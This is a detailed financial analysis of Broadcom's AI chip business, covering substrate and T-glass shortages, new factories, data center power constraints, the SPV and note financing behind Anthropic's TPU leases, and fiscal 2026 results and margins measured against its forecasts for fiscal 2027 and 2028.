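The substrate connects the chip's closely spaced contacts to the much more widely spaced ones on the circuit board. Manufacturers build it by adding layers of copper wiring and insulating film to both sides of a stiff core. Ibiden and Unimicron are two of the largest makers. A bigger accelerator needs a bigger substrate, often with more layers, which takes more factory time to make and is more likely to contain a defect.

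T-glass is a glass cloth in the substrate's core that keeps the substrate flat. Ordinary substrate materials expand more than silicon when heated. Suppose a substrate 100 millimeters wide expands by 10 millionths of its width more than silicon for each degree, and the assembler heats it by 200 degrees to melt the solder. The substrate then expands 0.2 millimeters more than silicon of the same width, which is more than the usual distance between neighboring contacts. This mismatch can warp the package or crack the joints. T-glass reduces it by expanding about half as much as ordinary glass fiber.

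Most T-glass comes from one Japanese company, Nitto Boseki, which planned its main expansion for 2027. T-glass was already scarce in 2025. Substrate makers usually buy it rather than Broadcom, so a reservation with a substrate maker is worth little if that company can't get enough T-glass. Checking whether it can means looking at least two suppliers down the chain.

Of the chip's parts, substrates seem to worry Broadcom most. Tan told analysts in September that "specific issues" with substrates had led the company to build its own capacity, which it has not done for wafers or memory.

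### Broadcom's own factories

Broadcom is building the substrate plant in Singapore with a partner it hasn't named. Tan said the plant would begin operating in fiscal 2027 and address a key part of the company's supply bottlenecks. Blayne Curtis of Jefferies asked whether any accelerator customer had decided to use it, but Tan didn't answer that part of the question.

The plant probably won't add much to revenue in fiscal 2027. Customers have to test substrates from a new factory before they use them with expensive chips, and early yields are usually poor. The plant will also need T-glass cloth, so it relieves a shortage of substrate factories but not of the cloth. The plant could matter much more in fiscal 2028, when Broadcom has to double its AI revenue again.

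Broadcom is also expanding its laser factories in the United States and Singapore. Kawwas told analysts that it was more than tripling their capacity from a year earlier and would add much more over the next two years, as Millward also reported. Until now, Broadcom has made all the indium phosphide wafers for its fiber-optic products at one site in Breinigsville, Pennsylvania, where a serious accident could delay entire clusters.

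Broadcom's capital spending shows that this push is recent. The company spent $250 million in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 and, according to Broadcom (2026), $231 million in the second. It then spent $532 million in the third quarter and planned $1.4 billion for the fourth, which would be more than half of the year's total of about $2.4 billion. The December 9 results should show whether Broadcom spent that much.

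Even $2.4 billion is less than 2% of the purchase commitments. Broadcom is filling particular gaps and will still depend on other companies for most of its supply. EconoTimes reports that Broadcom has named optical components and printed circuit boards as supply limits, and the new plants help only with optical components.

### Server memory

Customers also have to find parts that Broadcom doesn't sell. An accelerator can't run without a host computer, which needs its own processors and ordinary memory. In September, Tan listed this server memory among the things that could delay a data center.

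The shortage of server memory is partly a result of demand for accelerators, which use high-bandwidth memory. The same companies make both kinds, often in the same factories, and Micron estimates that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about as much wafer area as three gigabytes of ordinary memory. Shifting production to high-bandwidth memory therefore reduces the supply of ordinary memory. When Broadcom secures more high-bandwidth memory for its chips, it can make it harder for its own customers to get ordinary memory for their servers.

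### Land, power and buildings

In September, several analysts asked about "land, power and shell", the industry's phrase for a site, its electricity supply and the empty building. James Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked whether this was the largest constraint for fiscal 2027. Tan called it "more than a big concern" and said it determined when customers could bring capacity into use.

The problem is mainly timing. Broadcom needs six months to a year to deliver an order, but a customer has to begin work on the site long before that. It must buy land, get permits, put up the building and install cooling. Meanwhile, the utility has to study whether its grid can carry the extra load, and may then have to build a substation or new power lines. In Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else, the utility Dominion Energy warned in 2024 that the largest new sites might wait up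 to seven years for a connection. A customer that starts looking for a site today is very unlikely to use it for chips bought in fiscal 2027.

Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own electricity with gas turbines. But turbines are also in short supply and also need permits.

Local opposition can stop a data center project that has both money and chips. Residents object to the noise, the water use and possibly higher electricity bills, and local officials often have to approve rezoning. Google withdrew its plans for a data center in Indianapolis in September 2025, just before the city council was due to vote. A company of Google's size can build somewhere else, but it has to repeat much of the process.

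Broadcom warns in its list of risks that customers may be unable to get the data center space, power or water they need. *Broadcom's debt push signals AI compute is becoming Wall Street asset class* (Yu, 2026) called financing a second bottleneck after the chips.

Broadcom allows for unfinished sites when it decides how many of its customers' gigawatts to count in the forecast. This makes the forecast more credible, but Broadcom can only judge the schedules its customers show it. A site that looked on track for summer 2027 when Tan spoke in September could easily slip into autumn, after the fiscal year ends.

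### How chips can be sold and still wait for a building

An equipment maker mounts Broadcom's finished accelerators on boards and builds the boards into racks before the racks go to a data center. Broadcom has usually recorded its revenue by then, so a delay at the data center may not affect its sales for some time.

Suppose a customer plans to install 100,000 chips a month starting in January, but the building isn't ready until July. If the customer keeps accepting deliveries, it will have 600,000 chips in storage by the end of June, and Broadcom's revenue won't show the delay. If the customer could then install 150,000 a month, it would need a year to use up the stored chips while new ones kept arriving at the old rate. More likely, it would ask Broadcom to slow deliveries. A late building in the first half of 2027 could therefore reduce Broadcom's sales in the second half, or in fiscal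 2028.

Tan estimates that a gigawatt of chips brings in $30 billion in revenue a year, so an AI company would lose $15 billion in revenue if those chips sat idle for six months. That could be as much as it paid Broadcom for them. The chips also lose value as newer ones come out. A customer that expects a delay therefore has a strong reason to postpone its order before the chips ship, if its contract allows that.

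## Who pays for the chips that Anthropic and OpenAI use?

Banks and investment firms finance chips that Anthropic leases through Broadcom. Anthropic repays them through rent, and Broadcom has promised to cover much of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. Two deals of this kind, in June and October 2026, totaled $98 billion, and Broadcom's guarantees on them could reach about $72.5 billion. Much less is known about how OpenAI will pay.

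### Why these two customers need help

Google and Meta can pay for chips out of their advertising profits, but Anthropic and OpenAI have no such business. OpenAI was losing money when it signed its agreement with Broadcom. Anthropic disclosed steep losses when it filed to sell shares on October 26, according to *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

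A fast-growing AI company can run short of cash even if every chip it buys is a good investment. Suppose a gigawatt of chips costs $20 billion and then brings in $12 billion a year after other costs (both figures are invented). The chips pay for themselves in 20 months. But a company that buys one gigawatt this year and two gigawatts next year needs $40 billion in the second year, when the first gigawatt brings in only $12 billion. It needs the other $28 billion from outside, and it would need more if it grew faster.

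Anthropic could borrow the money itself, but lenders charge a young, unprofitable company high interest. It could also sell shares, but that would reduce its existing owners' stake. Leasing spreads the cost over the years in which the chips earn money, and the lenders can take the chips if Anthropic stops paying rent.

### The money in the June deal

The June deal paid for Anthropic's first gigawatt of TPUs. The newsletter writer capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, pieced together the arrangement from several companies' filings and from press reports. It works roughly like this:

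1. Investors set up an SPV and put in about $800 million of their own money. The SPV borrows about $35 billion more.
2. The SPV buys the racks of TPUs.
3. Anthropic leases the racks for five years and runs them in Fluidstack's data centers.
4. The SPV uses Anthropic's rent to pay its lenders.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the missing rent, up to $29 billion.

The investors' own money is about 2% of the total, so a small loss would wipe it out. The lenders are relying on Anthropic's rent and Broadcom's guarantee.

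That guarantee made the loans cheaper. It let the senior part of the debt, which the SPV repays first, get investment-grade credit ratings, according to *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026). Each percentage point cut from the interest rate on $35 billion saves $350 million a year.

Broadcom said in its June quarterly report that its exposure will grow as Anthropic receives the racks and shrink as Anthropic pays rent. The $29 billion is the maximum exposure. As capefearadvisors points out, accounting rules require Broadcom to state this figure before subtracting anything it could recover. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or sell the racks, but no one knows what used TPUs would sell for.

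Broadcom may not have sold the racks itself. capefearadvisors says the SPV paid Google for the hardware, while Broadcom reports only that an investment partner took over agreements to buy racks. Google's finance chief has said that the company's cloud backlog includes sales of TPU hardware, so Google may well have been the seller. In that case the $35 billion includes Google's profit too, which would help explain why it seems so high for little more than a gigawatt.

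Because the SPV is a separate company, its loans don't appear among Anthropic's debts unless accounting rules treat Anthropic as controlling it. But Anthropic must still report the rent it owes as a lease liability. The arrangement mainly changes who borrows the money, not how much Anthropic must eventually pay.

### The $42 billion of notes

Broadcom had already agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. Under an agreement effective March 31, 2026, Anthropic can give Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes, which are formal promises to pay later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the terms, using contracts that Anthropic published with its share filing.

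Anthropic can use the notes only in place of the quarterly equipment rent that one of its subsidiaries owes Broadcom. It can't exchange them for cash. Anthropic can therefore keep using the chips while it postpones some of the payments.

The interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% for notes that Anthropic issues while it is in breach of the agreement. Broadcom adds the interest to the amount owed every quarter instead of collecting it in cash, so it compounds. If Anthropic postponed $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9% or $1.90 billion at 13%.

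The notes can also be converted into Anthropic shares. Anthropic has blacked out several of the conversion prices, so outsiders can't work out how large a stake Broadcom might get. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report of October 1, mentioned a possible value of $2 trillion for Anthropic at its share offering. At that valuation, $42 billion would buy about 2% of the company. Broadcom may also bring in a financing partner instead of providing all the money itself.

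The notes could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic has committed to pay for a five-year lease of TPU capacity. That is about $25 billion a year if the payments are even.

Broadcom has some protection. In April, Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and Anthropic may have to add more. Certain defaults would also make a large part of the remaining rent due at once and limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. The notes could therefore help Anthropic through a temporary cash shortage but might be of little use in a serious crisis.

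Anthropic told investors that it didn't expect to sell any notes before completing its share offering. Until it sells some, the $42 billion is an unused credit line from Broadcom.

### The platform for 20 gigawatts

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone described the June deal as the first transaction of a shared financing platform, which they designed to support more than 20 gigawatts of Broadcom-based computing through 2028 (Apollo, 2026). They named Anthropic and OpenAI as intended users.

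By August, Broadcom was discussing the next deal. Dina, citing Bloomberg, reported that it could total as much as $100 billion, with $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt and roughly $30 billion of junior debt, which the borrower repays only after the senior debt. Broadcom would have guaranteed part of the senior debt, and the chips would have gone to Anthropic and other companies.

### The $63 billion deal in October

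The deal announced on October 26 was smaller. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new special-purpose vehicle that will buy accelerators and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. The companies expected deliveries to start in calendar 2027.

The debt has two layers. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the first-lien loans, whose lenders have the first claim on the equipment. Blackstone is the only firm that has committed money to the second-lien loans, whose lenders have a claim on the equipment only after the first-lien lenders are repaid.

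Broadcom is providing "residual value support" equal to the whole first-lien amount. Under an ordinary residual value guarantee, it would have to make up the difference if the equipment turned out to be worth less than an agreed sum. 황 (2026) noted in the Korean news report *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원* that the companies had not disclosed when Broadcom would have to pay.

The announcement doesn't give the split of the $63 billion. Two unnamed people familiar with the deal told Reuters that the first-lien part was about $43.5 billion, or 69%, which leaves about $19.5 billion for the second lien. On October 27, Broadcom also notified the US securities regulator of an obligation. According to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026), the notice came under Item 2.03, which covers new debts and certain obligations that don't appear on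 a company's balance sheet.

If Bloomberg's account of the August talks was right, the deal shrank by roughly a third while Broadcom's support grew from covering part of the senior debt to covering all of it. Lenders may have wanted more protection, or Broadcom may have divided a larger plan into several deals, starting with Anthropic's.

### How the deals overlap

The four headline figures total $265 billion, but that sum is meaningless because it counts some equipment two or three times.

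| Arrangement | Amount | What it measures | Relation to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note agreement, March 2026 | Up to $42 billion | Rent that Anthropic may postpone | Part of the $125.2 billion |
| Five-year TPU lease | $125.2 billion | Rent over the whole lease | Probably for capacity from 2027 |
| June SPV | $35 billion | Money to buy the first gigawatt | Separate equipment |
| October SPV | $63 billion | Money to buy equipment from 2027 | Its rent is probably part of the $125.2 billion |

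The October equipment is part of the capacity agreement that Broadcom announced in April, and the lease appears to cover the same capacity. If so, the $63 billion is the price of the equipment, and the $125.2 billion includes the rent that repays it. The lease total probably doesn't include the June racks, since Broadcom had already transferred those leases to its investment partner.

The two SPV deals pay for different equipment, so their amounts can be added together. This gives the $98 billion total and the $72.5 billion of possible guarantees ($29 billion plus $43.5 billion). Broadcom is unlikely to owe the full $72.5 billion at any one time, because Anthropic will be paying rent on the June racks while it receives the later ones.

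Adding the $42 billion of notes to the guarantees could overstate Broadcom's exposure. If Anthropic can still use notes after an SPV takes over the equipment, and Broadcom pays the SPV's rent in cash in return for them, that cash would repay some of the loans that Broadcom guarantees. Broadcom's exposure would still rise, because some of the cash would go toward interest and the second lien, but by less than $42 billion.

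The same lease may require more deals. Rent of $25 billion a year for five years could repay about $100 billion at 8% interest, which is well above $63 billion and equal to the highest total in the August talks. This is weak evidence, because some of the rent may instead pay for services or someone's profit.

The October deal also supports the 2027 forecast better than a customer's plans do, because lenders have committed the money. If all $63 billion went to Broadcom and it delivered everything by October 31, 2027, the deal would cover 55% of the $115 billion forecast. Some deliveries could easily come later, and some of the money may pay for equipment or costs that don't count as Broadcom's AI revenue.

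But it doesn't show how much Broadcom earns per gigawatt. If the $63 billion covers all five gigawatts that Anthropic plans for 2027, the price is $12.6 billion per gigawatt, close to Rasgon's low estimate. If it covers the 3.5 gigawatts in the April filing, the price is $18 billion.

### What would happen if Anthropic stopped paying?

In a simplified example with invented numbers, an SPV borrows $10 billion at 8% to buy racks, and Anthropic pays $2.5 billion a year in rent, enough to repay the debt in five years. After two years, Anthropic stops paying. The SPV still owes $4.5 billion to first-lien lenders and $2 billion to second-lien lenders. Broadcom has promised to cover any shortfall on the first-lien debt.

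| Sale price of the racks | Broadcom pays | Second-lien lenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | Nothing | $0.5 billion |
| $4 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |
| $2 billion | $2.5 billion | $2 billion |

The first-lien lenders get all their money back in every case. The second-lien lenders take the first losses, and once they have lost their $2 billion, Broadcom bears the loss from any further fall in the price.

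If Broadcom had the same choice as in the June deal, it could take over the lease instead of selling the racks. It would then owe $2.5 billion a year for three more years and could look for another company to rent the racks. If Google rented them for $1.7 billion a year, Broadcom would lose $2.4 billion over the three years, about as much as in the worst case in the table.

TPUs are safer collateral than most custom accelerators because Google could use them too. In a general slump, though, Google might not want more, and newer TPUs would have made the old ones less valuable. Broadcom might have to pay on its guarantees in the same year that it lost new orders from its largest customer.

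Broadcom's guarantees total up to $72.5 billion, which is more than the company itself owed in May ($66.7 billion) and three times the cash it held in August. In its June report, Broadcom warned investors that such guarantees could increase its exposure to customers' defaults and that it might need to raise new money, perhaps on poor terms.

Still, Broadcom could make money on the October deal even if Anthropic defaulted. Suppose Broadcom sells $63 billion of equipment at a gross margin of 50%, delivers it all at once, and has the debt repaid at the same pace as in the example. Its gross profit is $31.5 billion. If Anthropic defaulted after one year, about $36 billion of first-lien debt would remain, so Broadcom would lose more than its gross profit only if the racks fetched less than about $5 billion. After two years, only $28 billion would remain, and even worthless racks would cost Broadcom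 less than it had earned. (This leaves out Broadcom's other costs, interest that builds up after the default, and any notes.)

Broadcom's guarantee can last for years after the company records the revenue. A default in 2029 could therefore be very expensive for Broadcom without affecting whether it met its fiscal 2027 forecast.

### Is Broadcom funding its own sales?

Critics call these deals circular. A supplier helps a customer pay for its products, reports higher sales, and cites those sales as evidence of strong demand. If the customer could not have bought the products without that help, some of that demand depends on the supplier's willingness to take risks.

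Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel did this in the late 1990s. They lent money to new phone and internet companies, which spent it on the lenders' equipment. When many of those companies failed after 2000, the equipment makers lost both the loans and the future sales.

The notes are the clearest case of circular financing at Broadcom. If Anthropic pays a quarter's rent with a note and Broadcom keeps it, no cash changes hands. The SPVs are different because outsiders provide the money for the equipment. Broadcom's guarantees make them partly circular too, but in an ordinary year the cash comes from the lenders and then from Anthropic's customers.

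Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Broadcom has "potential conflicts of interest" as both its hardware supplier and its financing partner, and that these could affect Anthropic's access to computing power, KSL reported. For example, if Broadcom delivered chips late, Anthropic might hesitate to withhold payment from a company that was also its lender. Broadcom's pricing could also limit how much capacity Anthropic can get.

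Robert Leitao, managing partner of Rothschild & Co, is more worried about how few companies are involved. He told Reuters that the financing amounts to a "concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough revenue to support it. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, thinks Broadcom had to follow Nvidia, which was already using its own finances to support chip sales.

Google and Amazon, which sell Anthropic computing power, also finance it and own shares in it. Some of their further funding depends on milestones. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If revenue fell short, Anthropic could lose access to some of that money just when it needed help paying for computing power.

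The credit rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, KSL reported, but warned that the risk would grow if it did several such deals in a short time. Broadcom had done two in less than five months, and the platform's target implies many more. At $11.5 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts of chips would cost $230 billion to $400 billion. If Broadcom supported 69% of that, as it did in October, its guarantees would total $159 billion to $276 billion before any repayments. Broadcom probably can't keep guaranteeing deals at this rate through 2028 unless lenders start accepting less protection.

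Broadcom's deals are also hard to follow. An outsider has to combine filings and press reports from several companies to work out who bears the loss if Anthropic defaults.

Nvidia is trying to rely more on outsiders to value the equipment. In August, according to 황, it announced plans with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion over time, with the firms making their own valuations. Nvidia has an advantage because thousands of companies can use a secondhand GPU. Lenders have less reason to trust the resale value of a TPU, which is probably why Broadcom has to guarantee it.

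### Does Broadcom have a good answer?

Tan argues that the demand is real and that outside investors agree. In the October announcement, he said the need for AI computing was growing at an extraordinary pace and that the deal "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth".

The deal shows that capital is available, but it is weaker evidence that lenders trust Anthropic to pay. The first-lien lenders can turn to Broadcom if the equipment loses its value, so they are largely judging Broadcom's credit. The second-lien lenders don't have that protection, so Blackstone's willingness to commit money there is good evidence that at least one experienced investor expects Anthropic to keep paying. But the second lien, at about $19.5 billion, is less than a third of the deal, and Blackstone may not be providing all of it.

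Tan also argues that revenue from the chips will easily cover their cost, because he estimates that each gigawatt will bring in $30 billion a year. The $125.2 billion lease works out to $5 billion a year per gigawatt if it covers five gigawatts, or about $7 billion if it covers 3.5. Either amount is less than a quarter of the revenue Tan estimates. Even if each gigawatt earned only half as much, Anthropic would have about $8 billion to $10 billion per gigawatt left each year after paying the rent.

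That isn't all profit, since Anthropic also has to pay for buildings, electricity, host computers and staff, and not every chip serves customers. Revenue per gigawatt could also fall as capacity grows. Anthropic can use the first gigawatt to serve the customers willing to pay the most, but it may have to lower prices to attract new customers for later ones. OpenAI, Google and others will be adding capacity at the same time.

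Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $33 billion a year, according to Rijo's site. The new lease alone would take roughly three-quarters of that. Anthropic also has $269 billion of computing contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the same site.

But the new equipment only starts arriving in 2027, so Anthropic doesn't have to pay the new rent out of its revenue from early 2026. Its annualized revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and April. If revenue doubled again by the time all the equipment was running, the lease would take a little under 40% of it. Doubling seems quite achievable for a company growing this fast, though the contracts with the cloud companies leave much less room for a disappointing year than Tan's estimate suggests.

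The circularity objection shows that Broadcom's sales depend on Anthropic's continued growth and that Broadcom has kept much of the risk that other chip buyers normally bear themselves. It doesn't show that the demand is fake, because Anthropic's customers are real and their payments have grown very quickly.

### What is known about OpenAI?

OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Broadcom included no investment or shares. Since then, the main public sign of a financing plan has been that OpenAI is one of the intended users of the June platform. The first two SPV deals were for Anthropic. The "other companies" in the August talks may have included OpenAI, but Dina's report doesn't name them.

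OpenAI needs much less money for its Broadcom chips in 2027 than Anthropic does. Its planned 1.3 gigawatts would cost $15 billion to $26 billion at the prices used above. If Microsoft buys 40% of the chips, as The Decoder reported, OpenAI would need $9 billion to $16 billion. Paying will be harder in 2028, when OpenAI plans to deploy more than five gigawatts.

Lenders may also be less willing to accept OpenAI's chips as collateral. Google could use TPUs that Anthropic gave up, but no one outside OpenAI and its partners has software ready for Jalapeño. Microsoft might take some, but presumably to run OpenAI's models, which would be less useful if OpenAI were in trouble. OpenAI designed the chip to run other companies' models too, so lenders could still sell it, but probably at a steep discount. Broadcom might have to guarantee more of the debt than it did for Anthropic, or OpenAI might have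 to pay more interest.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic filed publicly on October 26 to list its shares on Nasdaq, the same day that Broadcom and its partners announced the $63 billion deal. The proposed ticker is ANT, according to AiSeek. Anthropic left the number of shares and the price range blank. It listed a maximum of $1 billion only as a placeholder for calculating the registration fee, not as an estimate of how much it hopes to raise.

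A successful share offering by Anthropic would make Broadcom's guarantees safer. If Anthropic sold 3% of the company at a $2 trillion valuation, for example, it would raise $60 billion, enough for more than two years of rent on the $125.2 billion lease. It would also have less reason to use Broadcom's notes, since few companies with plenty of cash would choose to postpone rent at 9% interest.

KSL warned on the day of the filing that losses and security concerns could put investors off. If investors valued Anthropic at much less, or the offering were delayed, Anthropic would have to depend more on lenders and suppliers. Broadcom would then have to choose between guaranteeing more of Anthropic's debt and accepting slower sales.

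## Have sales and profits since March kept pace with the forecast?

Broadcom's AI sales have grown faster than its forecasts require. Quarterly AI revenue doubled between February and August 2026, and the company expected $21.7 billion in the quarter that ended on November 1. From that level, AI revenue needs to grow by about 6% a quarter to total $100 billion in fiscal 2027, or just under 12% to total $115 billion. Profits have also risen quickly, although gross profit is now a smaller share of sales. But on December 4 the shares closed about where they were before Tan made the forecast.

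### Results against guidance

| Quarter of fiscal 2026 | AI revenue guidance | Result | Growth from a year earlier | Growth from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, ended February 1 | $8.2 billion | $8.4 billion | 106% | About 30% |
| Second, ended May 3 | $10.7 billion | $10.8 billion | 143% | 29% |
| Third, ended August 2 | $16.0 billion | $16.7 billion | 221% | 54% |
| Fourth, ended November 1 | $21.7 billion | Due December 9 | 236% if met | 30% if met |

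Broadcom beat its guidance by 1% to 4% each time. If it does so again, fourth-quarter AI revenue will be between $21.9 billion and $22.7 billion. A large miss seems unlikely, because a month of the quarter had already passed when Broadcom gave the guidance.

Broadcom's sales outside AI were slightly lower than planned in the third quarter. In June, the company expected $8.9 billion from software and $4.5 billion from non-AI chips, according to MarketBeat's transcript, but it got $8.8 billion and $4.2 billion. Total revenue was $29.6 billion, just above the guidance of $29.4 billion, because AI sales more than made up for the shortfall.

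### Orders and the raised outlook

Customers placed more than $30 billion of AI orders in the quarter that ended on May 3, nearly three times what Broadcom shipped. Tan said in June that customers were ordering early because they also had to secure wafers, memory and electricity. Broadcom could by then see demand into 2028, compared with through 2027 in March.

Tan said the orders were not for immediate delivery and described some of the dates as hopes, so the orders are better evidence of demand than of timing. He gave no comparable figure for new orders in September.

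These orders and the $73 billion backlog from December total more than $103 billion. Broadcom expects to deliver about $58 billion of AI products in fiscal 2026, which should leave at least $45 billion for later years. This is a rough minimum because it leaves out most of the orders from the first and third quarters.

In September, Broadcom raised its outlook for AI revenue in fiscal 2026 from $56 billion to $58 billion. But in June, Tan had also said that AI revenue in the second half of the year would be double the first half's $19.2 billion, which implied $57.6 billion for the year. First-half revenue, the third-quarter result and the fourth-quarter guidance also add up to $57.6 billion, so the increase was smaller than it looks.

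The new forecast of $115 billion for fiscal 2027 wasn't a complete surprise either. Tan officially repeated "in excess of $100 billion" in June, but he also told JPMorgan's Harlan Sur that 2027 would be "in the range of 2x" 2026, and twice the 2026 figure of $56 billion is $112 billion. The forecast of $230 billion for fiscal 2028 was a bigger surprise, because in June Tan had promised only substantial growth for that year.

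Thuener told analysts that Broadcom does not intend to update these two forecasts every quarter, so it won't be a sign of trouble if the company says nothing new about them on December 9. But Tan said Broadcom would raise the forecast if it secured more supply.

### How much growth does the forecast still require?

If AI revenue is $21.7 billion in the quarter before fiscal 2027 and then grows by the same percentage, *g*, every quarter, the year's total in billions of dollars is 21.7 × [(1 + *g*) + (1 + *g*)² + (1 + *g*)³ + (1 + *g*)⁴]. The total is $100.6 billion at 6% growth and $116.2 billion at 12%. Reaching $115 billion would take growth of 11.6% a quarter.

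| Path from $21.7 billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | $21.7 billion | $21.7 billion | $21.7 billion | $21.7 billion | $86.8 billion |
| 6% a quarter | $23.0 billion | $24.4 billion | $25.8 billion | $27.4 billion | $100.6 billion |
| 12% a quarter | $24.3 billion | $27.2 billion | $30.5 billion | $34.1 billion | $116.2 billion |
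| 5% for two quarters, then 26% | $22.8 billion | $23.9 billion | $30.1 billion | $38.0 billion | $114.8 billion |
| $5 billion more each quarter | $26.7 billion | $31.7 billion | $36.7 billion | $41.7 billion | $136.8 billion |

These rates are far below the 54% growth of the third quarter and the 30% that Broadcom expected for the fourth. The forecast also implies a slowdown in dollar terms. Broadcom added $5.9 billion of quarterly AI revenue in the third quarter and expected to add $5 billion in the fourth. If it kept adding $5 billion a quarter, its 2027 AI revenue would exceed $115 billion by more than $20 billion.

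Recent growth may be a poor guide to future sales, though, because sales rise unevenly, jumping when a large customer starts taking a new chip. Ironwood accounted for much of the jump in the third quarter, and the next jumps depend on the TPU 8i and Jalapeño.

Tan expects more of the 2027 shipments in the second half of the year, and the fourth path in the table is one example. On that path, Broadcom could forecast only $23 billion for the first quarter and still reach $115 billion, but it would need $68 billion in the last two quarters. A delay of a few weeks at the end of October 2027 could then move billions of dollars into fiscal 2028.

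All these paths start from fourth-quarter AI revenue. If that revenue were $20.7 billion instead of $21.7 billion, the quarterly growth needed for $115 billion would rise from 11.6% to 13.6%.

Reaching $230 billion in fiscal 2028 would be much harder. If Broadcom's revenue grows by 12% a quarter through fiscal 2027, it will then have to grow by about 22% a quarter. If faster growth late in fiscal 2027 lifted revenue to $38 billion in the last quarter, it would then have to grow by only about 17% a quarter.

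### How do these sales compare with Nvidia's?

Nvidia is still much larger. It reported $51.2 billion of data center revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2025, more than twice what Broadcom expected for a quarter that ended a year later. Nvidia has grown since then, so the gap between their sales in the same quarter is even wider.

Nvidia's data center business sold $115.2 billion in the year that ended in January 2025, up from $47.5 billion the year before. Broadcom forecasts almost the same amount, $115 billion, for fiscal 2027. So a chip supplier has already more than doubled its sales from a base like Broadcom's, using many of the same suppliers. The comparison isn't exact, because Nvidia's revenue includes equipment that Broadcom's customers buy elsewhere.

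### Why gross margin is falling

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of making the products. Operating margin is the share left after also subtracting research, sales and administrative costs. Broadcom emphasizes versions of these margins that, like its adjusted EBITDA, exclude the costs of stock compensation and amortization.

| Share of revenue in fiscal 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth-quarter guidance |
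|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 77.0% | 77.1% | 75.0% | About 73% |
| Operating expenses | 10.6% | 9.8% | 7.1% | About 7% |
| Operating margin | 66.4% | 67.3% | 67.9% | About 66% |

In March, Tan denied that selling more AI products would reduce Broadcom's gross margin, but that has turned out to be wrong, at least for the company as a whole. By September, Broadcom expected a gross margin four percentage points lower than in the first quarter, and Thuener attributed the decline to accelerators and the growing amount of memory in them.

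Broadcom's explanation for the decline in gross margin changed. In June, Spears said the coming decline reflected the mix between chips and software, not a structural change in the chip business. Software has a gross margin of 93% or 94%, so the company's average falls whenever chips grow faster. But software's share of revenue fell only from 32% to 30% in the third quarter, which accounts for about 0.6 points of the 2.1-point drop in gross margin. Most of the drop came from the chip business, where gross margin fell from about 70% to 67%.

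(Thuener first gave the chip figure as 76% on the September call and corrected it to 67% later. The correction must be right. With software at 94%, a chip margin of 76% would have put the whole company at 81%, not 75%.)

The changing mix of products seems to explain most of the decline in chip gross margin. That margin was about 68% in the first quarter, assuming software's was 93% then too. It rose to 70% when networking reached almost 40% of AI revenue, and fell to 67% when accelerators' share grew again.

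Broadcom does not publish its gross margin on accelerators, but its results allow an estimate. Between the second and third quarters, chip revenue rose by $5.8 billion and gross profit on chips rose by about $3.5 billion, or 61 cents for each extra dollar of sales. Accelerators made up nearly all the extra sales. If margins on other chips didn't change, accelerators earn a gross margin of roughly 60%, compared with about 77% for Broadcom's other chips.

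So Tan and Spears may have been right in June that individual products were about as profitable as before. But that wouldn't make the March claim correct, because AI growth now comes mostly from the lower-margin product.

### What expensive memory does to the margin

Memory lowers the percentage even when it doesn't lower the profit. Suppose Broadcom sells an accelerator for $10,000. It costs $4,000 to make, including $2,000 of high-bandwidth memory, so the gross profit is $6,000, or 60%. Then the price of the memory doubles. If Broadcom adds the extra $2,000 to the price with a 15% markup, the chip sells for $12,300 and costs $6,000. Gross profit rises to $6,300, but gross margin falls to 51%. (These prices are invented.)

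The same thing happens if the price of memory doesn't rise but the customer wants more of it, as with the TPU 8i, which has more memory than Ironwood. Broadcom earns a high margin on its own designs and a low one on parts it buys and resells.

Broadcom's gross profit rose from $14.9 billion in the first quarter to $22.2 billion in the third, even as its gross margin fell. This is the best argument for Tan's advice to analysts, which Millward quoted, to "stop focusing on gross margin". Broadcom would earn less money if it turned down the extra memory business to protect its margin. But the lower margin makes a given amount of AI revenue worth less to shareholders than it would have been at the margins of early 2026.

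### Why operating margin has held up

Operating margin has stayed near 66% because Broadcom's spending on research, sales and administration has barely grown. It was $2.1 billion in the third quarter, 3% more than a year earlier, while revenue rose 86%. Designing an accelerator costs about the same whether the customer buys 100,000 or a million of them.

Broadcom can't offset declines in gross margin much longer by reducing operating expenses as a share of revenue. Those expenses were already down to 7% of revenue in the third quarter, so even eliminating them would offset only seven more points of decline. Broadcom expected operating margin to fall by about two points in the fourth quarter from the third, which would be the first drop of the fiscal year.

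Tan told analysts in September that Broadcom was on target to earn more than $30 a share in fiscal 2028, which gives a rough idea of the margin he expects. If software and non-AI chip revenue stays at the levels forecast for the fourth quarter, it will add $52 billion to the $230 billion of AI revenue. With its current share count, interest costs and tax rate, Broadcom would then need an operating margin of about 63% to earn $30 a share.

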